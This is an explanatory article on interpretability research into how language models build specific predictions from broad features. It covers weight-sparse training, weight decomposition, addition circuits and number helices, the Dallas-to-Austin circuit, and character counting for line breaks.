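Gao and colleagues avoid a replacement model by training a transformer that is itself easier to interpret. In work OpenAI released in November 2025, they train models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They also keep only a quarter of the activations at each node location.

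Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quote to end a string. For each task, they automatically searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

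The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Both neurons are broad, since neither depends on what the string contains, but together they produce a specific prediction of which quote closes the string.

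Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would lower the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes made the full model choose the wrong number of closing brackets. These results are stronger evidence for the account than the circuit's size, because a wrong account would probably not have predicted two unusual errors.

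The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, fewer nonzero weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple.

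Two later studies qualify the result. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* reports an automatic method that could describe up to 20–30% of the high-impact nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models, so most of these weights remain unexplained even in sparse models. *Sparse but Not Simpler (2026)* examines vision transformers with weights removed after training. Their circuits had fewer weights only because the models did, and made up at least as large a share of the model's weights as before. Removing weights after training is different from training with sparse weights throughout, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a smaller circuit performs a simpler computation.

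Gao and colleagues studied an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They tried this on two tasks and call the work preliminary.

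### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from an ordinary trained model and write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of its input lies along one direction, v, and outputs that amount times a vector u. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (2, 0), the input (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with v, so the output is 5 × (2, 0) = (10, 0). The input (4, −3) is perpendicular to v, so the output is zero. An auxiliary network learns to predict which parts matter at each token, and training reduces the number of parts that matter.

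A part counts as unimportant only if the model can do without it no matter which other unimportant parts are also removed. For example, suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most.

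They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, with an average of 205 at each token. When they repeated the training with half to four times as many available parts, the number in use barely changed, whereas larger transcoders split their latents more finely.

The parts can span several attention heads. Methods that study one head at a time handle such parts badly. One query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

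On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One pathway carries the information that the princess is female forward to "lost", and another detects the verb and promotes pronouns. Both pathways are broad, and "her" fits both. Six parts of the model were enough to reproduce the prediction, giving "her" a probability of 0.895. But when an adversary chose how much of the supposedly unimportant parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 parts, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six parts promote "her", but other parts suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem affects much published work that looks for the smallest circuit behind a behaviour.

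The decomposition also has limits. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. A stronger adversary than the one used to train the decomposition can still wreck the output. The decomposition initially did better than transcoders, but that advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective. Its graphs rely on gradients, which summarise how parts interact in an MLP layer but don't explain the interaction.

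*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks (2026)* searches only for the parts of a network that process a chosen set of texts, which takes much less computation. *Weights Read and Write Features (2026)* decomposes activations and weights together, so that each part of a weight matrix comes with the features it reads and writes.

### What each method can reveal

| Method | What it works on | What you learn about how a feature is built | What stays hidden |
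|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | Which features are present before and after a layer | The computation in between |
| Transcoder | Inputs and outputs of an MLP layer | Which earlier latents feed a later one, and how strongly | Attention, and which of the weights the model really uses |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and a set of transcoders | What added up to make a latent fire on that prompt | Reasons for attention, silent latents, anything inside an error node |
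| Attention scores split by feature | Two positions in a text | Which pairs of features drew attention there | The general rule, and often the role of competing positions |
| Weight-sparse training | A new model trained for the purpose | Every connection and threshold in a small circuit | Whether an ordinary model does the same |
| Weight decomposition | The weights of an existing model, with data | Which parts of the weights a prediction depends on, even across heads | How the parts combine inside an MLP layer, and whether the method works on large models |

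## How do language models combine broad features into specific ones?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when given the prompt "36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues traced this computation with an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents contributed to which others on one prompt. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that computes its last digit. Nearly every latent on either path responds to many different sums. The paths combine into a response specific to 95 only in the last layers.

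### Two paths to 95

The rough path uses latents that respond to numbers of about the right size. A latent for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. The exact path uses last digits, regardless of size. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds a latent for sums ending in 5. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), compares the 6-plus-9 latent to an entry in a memorised addition table.

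The model needs this table because a single unit can't detect directly from the two numbers that their sum ends in 5. Suppose a unit fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, meaning its total before the threshold is positive for both. Those two totals add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, by the same identity that prevents one neuron from computing an exclusive OR. At least one of the second pair must then be positive, so the unit also fires on a sum of 4 or 6.

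There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The table below shows how many of these pairs each latent would respond to if it followed its label exactly, taking "near 92" to mean 88 to 97.

| Condition | Pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | 1,000 |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | 200 |
| Sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| Sum is between 88 and 97 | 935 |
| Sum is 95 | 96 |

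Features on the exact path get narrower and then broader. The 6-plus-9 latent is a conjunction, and "sum ends in 5" is a disjunction over five such pairs of digits (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8). The last step is another conjunction. Its two conditions each hold for about 10% of pairs, and both hold for about 1%. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer. If the estimate covered a range of twenty numbers, two candidates would remain.

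The paths can also combine without a unit that detects 95, because latents on both paths directly raise the scores of output tokens. Suppose the rough path adds 5 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and the exact path adds 5 to every number that ends in 5. Of the 199 possible sums, only the sum 95 gets a score of 10, while 28 get 5 and 170 get 0. Softmax then gives 95 a probability of about 84%. Without the exact path, each of the ten numbers from 88 to 97 would have a probability of about 9%. Adding two scores before a softmax works like multiplying two signals, because softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e⁵⁺⁵ = e⁵ × e⁵.

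### What happens when a path is suppressed

To test the graph, the team set groups of latents in the original model to the negative of their usual values, a stronger change than switching them off. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the rest of the exact path but left "near 92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" instead gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would give 92 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

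Suppressing the latents for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the rough path but did not affect the exact path. Suppressing the 6-plus-9 latents spread the answer over about five numbers, and suppressing the final latent for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider range. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for the digit arithmetic in the exact path.

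When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it gave a different account, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the attribution graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same latents as before.

### The 6-plus-9 latent outside arithmetic

Many of the texts that activate the 6-plus-9 latent don't look like addition problems. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The latent fires just before the year, where the next token should end in 5. Another is a table of astronomical measurements that last 38 or 39 minutes each, in which one measurement starts at minute 6 and should end at minute 45. In a third, monthly costs rise by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820.

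The latent is therefore specific to a pair of digits but responds in many kinds of text. On the *Polymer* citation, it works with latents for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the latent had little direct effect on the predicted year, but weakened later latents enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with the latent for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of digit addition than the answer of 98 in the earlier experiment, because the researchers activated a particular table entry and got the digit it should produce. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

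A model also has to use a sum as an intermediate step without giving it as the answer. For example, the model correctly completes the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The latents for 4 + 5 push towards an answer of 9, but they also feed into later latents that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other latents, which respond to the type of expression, favour this second use.

### Adding by rotating a helix

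*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account, based on how models represent numbers. The paper covers three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the token for a number, the residual stream places the number on several circles and along a straight line. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle of period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, so numbers that are T apart share a position. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

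On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are about 95 |

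Each circle is broad, since half of all numbers are odd, but together they single out 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and replaced the activations at that token with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.34, and a standard statistical approximation with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the statistical approximation on three other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J probably uses more than the helix to represent numbers.

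Kantamneni and Tegmark also offer a reason for using circles. They found that a straight line closely fit GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 (R² = 0.997). But adding numbers along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error on the line can turn 95 into 94, whereas circles with small periods place those two numbers far apart.

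In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The weak point is the rotation. It could rely on the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this computation in the model. GPT-J's MLP layers have no built-in multiplication, so its neurons would have to approximate the products.

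### Whether the two accounts are compatible

The two accounts seem largely compatible. A latent for sums ending in 5 responds to one part of the circle of period 10, and a latent for sums near 92 responds to one part of the circle of period 100. Ameisen and colleagues describe their latents as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method.

The best evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of that layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons has a response that repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and it writes to the circle with the same period.

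The model also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers inserted the relevant activations from the problem "6+8=" into another question about months, the model tended to answer February. How it converts 14 to February remains unexplained.

One of the 28 neurons shows how a lookup table and a rotation can both describe the same computation. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums. On questions about hours, one of this neuron's sums responds to starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. The other responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as six hours. The product detects both conditions at once, and any such pair adds up to a number that also leaves a remainder of 1. The neuron therefore acts as an entry in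 an addition table, like the 6-plus-9 latent but coarser. Its output is also an arrow on the circle of period 5, and the arrows from all the neurons with that period add up to one that points at the answer.

The match is incomplete. Seventeen of the 28 neurons divide the work in this way on months, weekdays and hours, but on plain addition both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers. Some latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, a pattern that no short list of circles can describe. The helix for the sum also matters less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, possibly because of Llama's multiplying neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suggest that the clock method may be one of several that a model uses together.

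### What the errors suggest

Suppose a model scores each possible answer to 36 + 59 by adding up the cosines of its angles from the correct answer on the four circles. The correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 and 96 score about 1.1. But 85 and 105 score about 3.8, because they match 95 on every circle except the one with period 100. A little noise is therefore more likely to cause an error of 10 than an error of 1.

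GPT-J's errors fit this prediction. When it answered a two-number problem incorrectly, its answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce the same kind of error, since a rough estimate that is off by 10 leaves the last digit correct. These errors therefore don't show which account is right.

Without the circle of period 2, the correct answer would score 3 and its neighbours about 2.1, shrinking the gap from 2.9 to 0.9. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that respond to whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers. These two broad detectors were therefore making the final answer more specific.

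Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 addition problems with seven numbers each. Most errors were multiples of 10 or 100. On problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. A model that stored only a number's approximate size would more often be off by one or two.

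The researchers also trained probes, which are simple read-outs from activations, to place each digit on its own circle. The probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in base 10, but seldom more than 20% of the time in other bases. For two-digit numbers, the digit circles overlap with the helix, because the tens digit corresponds to the tenth of the period-100 circle where the number falls. The researchers then rotated one digit by half a turn. Rotating the tens digit, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10 to 15% of the time, and came close in about half of the attempts. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but they are probably not the model's only representation of a number.

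Evidence conflicts on whether mistakes in carrying cause errors in the tens digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's answers were 10 too low more often when the last digits required a carry, and found no significant difference. They concluded that the model makes these errors when reading the answer from the helix. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which covers sums of three numbers, does find carry errors. These errors lie close to the boundary between one digit and the next, while other errors are scattered.

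How the model splits numbers into tokens also affects its arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relation between errors and the number of carries, but on one class of problems the model always got the fourth digit of the answer wrong. Such a regular mistake suggests that the model follows a procedure rather than loosely matching remembered problems.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features for words can combine in the same way as features for numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups are broad, since Texas has many cities and there are many capitals, but only Austin fits both. The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so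 it doesn't rely entirely on working out the state.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps by suppressing each group of latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened the group that promotes capitals but left the Texas latents largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

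The researchers then used a prompt about Oakland to find the latents for California. Suppressing Texas and activating California on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, which could damage an answer for many reasons. Swaps needed a larger intervention when the replacement wasn't a US state.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tracing the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. They found 257 neurons that mattered for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model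 name the state instead of its capital.

Many of these neurons are broader than their group's name suggests. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and another to various places in Texas. One in the group that promotes "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Automatic descriptions can be wrong, but these suggest that the specific answer comes from combining the neurons. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand after seeing their descriptions, so it is less surprising that they match the earlier six groups.

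The same team later automated the grouping in *ADAG* (2026). Changing the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Changing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the most likely answer at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. Many of the groups hardly affected the output.

### Phrases and diagnoses

Some detectors respond to a phrase rather than to any one of its words. Ameisen and colleagues asked an 18-layer model which sport Michael Jordan plays and found a latent in layer 1 that responds to the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan". An attention head can carry information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where a threshold can keep the latent inactive unless both names are present. Layer 1 is the first layer of this model with an MLP, so the model combines the names about as early as it can.

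Other active latents in the same example were less specific. Some responded to "Michael" alone, some to other celebrities, and one responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Suppressing all of them together greatly weakened "basketball" as the answer, but this doesn't show how much the latent for the full name contributed. Gurnee and colleagues' work on small groups of neurons for two-word phrases is more direct evidence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a model could have separate detectors for only a tiny fraction of them.

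A detector can also draw on words spread across a paragraph. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked for one more symptom to check. Latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the description never mentioned it. Pregnancy contributed most to these latents, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed weakly. The latents promoted "visual disturbances", a warning sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. The unequal contributions look more like a weighted sum of evidence than a rule that requires every finding.

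### Evidence from newer models

The Dallas circuit is the best replicated, though mostly in small models. Besides the work on Llama, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced 100 questions of this type in Gemma 2 2B, using both transcoder latents and raw neurons. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a swap test on a version of the same model that compares each swap with a matched random control. The control is needed because a large change to the activations could alter the answer regardless of what the latents represent.

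These models and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024, and GPT-J dates from 2021. No one appears to have published a trace of either the addition circuit or the Dallas circuit in a leading model released in 2026. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tests more recent reasoning models on long additions. It attributes some of their errors to digits misaligned by the way the models split numbers into tokens, and others to mistakes in carrying. But it examines the models' answers rather than their activations, so it can't show whether they still use two paths or a helix.

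Newer models may well add differently, since the method depends partly on how numbers are split into tokens. Llama 3.1 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, whereas Gemma 2 9B has one per digit and so needs extra steps to combine digits into a number. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether circular representations form. When an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each as a sum modulo 1,000, which produces these representations. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on the training algorithm.

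## How do broadly tuned units track a quantity precisely?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, a rough path narrowed the answer to about ten numbers, and a separate signal for the last digit determined which one. A network can also locate a value using only broad units if their ranges overlap, a method called coarse coding.

### Counting borders

Suppose ten on/off units track a value between 0 and 150. If each unit covers its own stretch of 15, together they can distinguish ten positions. If you widen every range to 22.5, neighbouring ranges overlap by 7.5. Some values then switch on one unit and others switch on two, which gives 19 distinguishable positions, most of them 7.5 wide. The ten units together now locate the value more precisely, although each one is less precise on its own.

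Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, worked out how far this goes. They scattered n circular zones of radius r at random over a plane, with one on-off unit for each zone, and moved a dot along a straight line. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the border of a zone. The dot passes through every zone whose centre lies within r of the line, so the number of changes grows with both n and r:

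accuracy ∝ n × r

For example, suppose 100 units each respond to a circular zone in a square with sides of length 1. If each zone has a radius of 0.05, a line across the square passes through about 10 zones and the code changes about 20 times. With a radius of 0.1, it changes about 40 times. If each unit instead had a separate cell in a 10 by 10 grid, the units would distinguish only 10 positions along the line.

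In a space with k dimensions, the formula becomes

accuracy ∝ n × r^(k − 1)

An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so k is 6 and doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. But with a single quantity, k is 1 and the radius drops out of the formula. Hinton says in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that coarse coding does not help in one dimension. In the example above, each range has two ends, so ten on-off units can mark at most 20 borders, however wide their ranges are.

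Wide zones locate a single dot accurately but make it hard to separate several, because dots that are close together activate nearly the same units. Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the typical gap between items present at the same time. They also point out that nearby values share most of their units and therefore tend to have similar effects on the next layer. The network would gain nothing from the coarse code if it had to convert the code back into narrow detectors before using it.

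### Graded responses

For a single quantity, most of the gain in precision comes from units with graded responses. Suppose unit A responds most strongly at 40 and unit B at 55, and each response falls linearly from 1 at its peak to 0 at a distance of 15. When the value is 45, A responds at 2/3 and B at 1/3. The average of their preferred values, weighted by response, is 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 55 = 45, the true value. A's response alone could not distinguish 45 from 35, because it is 2/3 at both.

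The precision now depends on noise. If A's response is 0.1 too low and B's is 0.1 too high, the estimate moves by 1.5, a tenth of the distance between the two units. Hinton and colleagues note that their argument also applies to units with several activity levels, as long as the units' precision is limited, since a single noiseless unit could carry any amount of information.

### Ten latents for 150 character counts

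Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a language model has to track how many characters the line has so far, although its input is tokens, which carry no character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

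The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at a chosen width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. In their main example, the width is 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 when the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. In a matching text, the next word is "tin", which fits.

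Two latents in the attribution graph for this text fire on the last word. One is active at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. The researchers averaged each latent's activation at each count and found ten whose average rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. At most counts, two of the ten are active. Their ranges get wider as the count rises, so they track the count most precisely near the start of a line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that fire at particular locations.

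The researchers also averaged the residual stream vectors at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve in those dimensions. When the researchers rebuilt the averages from the ten latents alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. You would expect this if the latents interpolate as A and B do above.

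The network's character count is approximate. After the second layer, probes trained to pick the right count from 150 possible values had a typical error of about 5 characters. That is much finer than the 20-character range of a single latent, but still coarse for deciding whether one more word fits. The representation gets more precise over the next two layers.

### Why a single dimension would not serve

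A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count as one number along a single direction. A curve that steadily advances in some direction would also give a high R².

One problem with representing a count along a single direction is that high counts crowd together. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors, so the angle between two vectors matters more than their lengths. If the rest of a vector has length 10 and each character adds 1 in a perpendicular direction, the angle between the vectors for counts 10 and 11 is 2.7 degrees, but between counts 149 and 150 it is only 0.03 degrees. The model could separate the high counts only by using very large vectors.

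A single direction also makes it hard to compare two counts. An attention head scores a pair of positions with a dot product, and if each count is a single number, the score is essentially their product. A line at 42 characters out of 50 gives 42 × 50 = 2,100. A line at 60 out of 100 gives 6,000, although it has 40 characters left rather than 8.

On a circle, the head can make this comparison by rotating one of the counts. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 lies at 100 degrees. If the head turns every count forward by 16 degrees, its score is

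cos(2° × (width − count − 8))

The score is highest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width.

The plain circle still gives a broad response, with a score of 0.87 fifteen characters from the peak. Adding a wave that repeats twice per turn and another that repeats three times, then averaging all three, lowers this score to 0.46. The three waves take up six dimensions instead of two, and the extra dimensions make the comparison sharper. The average also ripples, falling to about −0.44 near 37 characters from the peak and returning to about zero near 60.

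Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, but the similarity turns negative for counts further apart and then positive again at greater distances. These ripples are a form of interference, and the softmax in the attention heads suppresses most of it. The real curve stretches at higher counts, so waves don't fit it exactly, but they capture at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

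### Adding up the count

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting, and their outputs affect the count about four times as much as the MLP layers' outputs do. For the first few tokens of a line, each first-layer head attends only to the preceding line break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output therefore depends on the approximate number of tokens in the line.

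For example, one head attends to the line break for about four tokens. While it does, it adds evidence for character counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80. By the time it stops attending to the line break completely, the line has about eight tokens of about five characters each, so the head adds evidence for a count near 40. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

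Other heads make the switch at different points in the line. Each first-layer head's output lies almost along a straight line in activation space, so no single head could produce the curve, but the sum of their outputs does. The five most important first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 8 characters.

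### Measuring the distance to the end of the line

Latents at line-break tokens represent the width of the preceding line. An attention head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head compares this width with the current count, using a rotation like the one above. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

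One boundary head's output doesn't distinguish 5 characters left from 17, just as unit A's doesn't distinguish 35 from 45. The model has several such heads, and each shifts the count by a different amount. In a group of three, one head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the possible numbers of remaining characters spaced evenly along it.

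The boundary heads use the coarse code directly. The model doesn't first build 150 narrow detectors for the count, which Hinton and colleagues said would defeat the purpose of coarse coding.

### A detector for words that won't fit

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate latents that respond to an approaching line end, whatever the next word is. Much later, the model combines these with latents for the word it is about to predict. The most influential latent in the graph for the "aluminum" text fires only when the next word is longer than the space left. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other latents do the opposite and fire only when the next word just fits.

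To see how the model combines the two quantities, the researchers averaged the activations near the end of the model for each number of characters left and each length of the next token. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other:

ReLU(length of next word − characters left)

This gives 10 − 8 = 2 for "aluminum" with its space and full stop, and 0 for "tin", since 4 − 8 is negative. If both quantities added to the same direction, a ten-character word with eight characters left would give the same total as an eight-character word with ten left, although only the second fits.

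On real text, a dividing plane of this kind had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place where a line should break scored higher than a randomly chosen place where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's guess about the next word, and others from using only three dimensions. The researchers didn't work out how the model handles words that take several tokens, but they found that it doesn't simply move the probability of every overlong word to the line break.

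### Ablations, substitutions and illusions

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by zeroing the main directions of the character count in one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Zeroing the two-dimensional representation of the number of characters left in the line had the same selective effect.

In the "aluminum" text, they also replaced a count of 42 with another count by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average vector for the other count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters left. These tests are more direct than zeroing because the model behaved as if the line had a different length, but the researchers report them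 for only one text.

The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to the string "@@", which can mark the start of a new line of text in records of changes to code. In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, predicting that this would disrupt the count. It did, and the model no longer favoured a line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the few that disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols. The strings that drew the most attention from the heads also tended to affect the prediction most.

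### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on several families of open models, using 1,000 documents, all with lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the count | R² of linear probe | Variance in top 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
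| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Model size doesn't explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 model predicts 19.7% of the breaks, while the much smaller Pythia model predicts 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from the text the models trained on.

The stronger models have smooth curves and hill-shaped latents, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the T-Tech researchers rebuilt most of the curve from a few selected latents. But the count is easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it is already clear after the first two layers. Three dimensions also capture about the same share of the curves' variance as six do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

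Some of these differences may come from the test. When every line has the same width, the number of characters left is always 150 minus the count, so probing can't reveal which of the two the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues used 28 widths, so the two can be distinguished. The open-model study also includes no interventions, so it can't show that the models use these curves to place line breaks.

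In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained these weights to move the model's internal representation of the count towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the output instead reduced the error to 4.6, and most of the difference between the two methods came from texts with only a few earlier lines.

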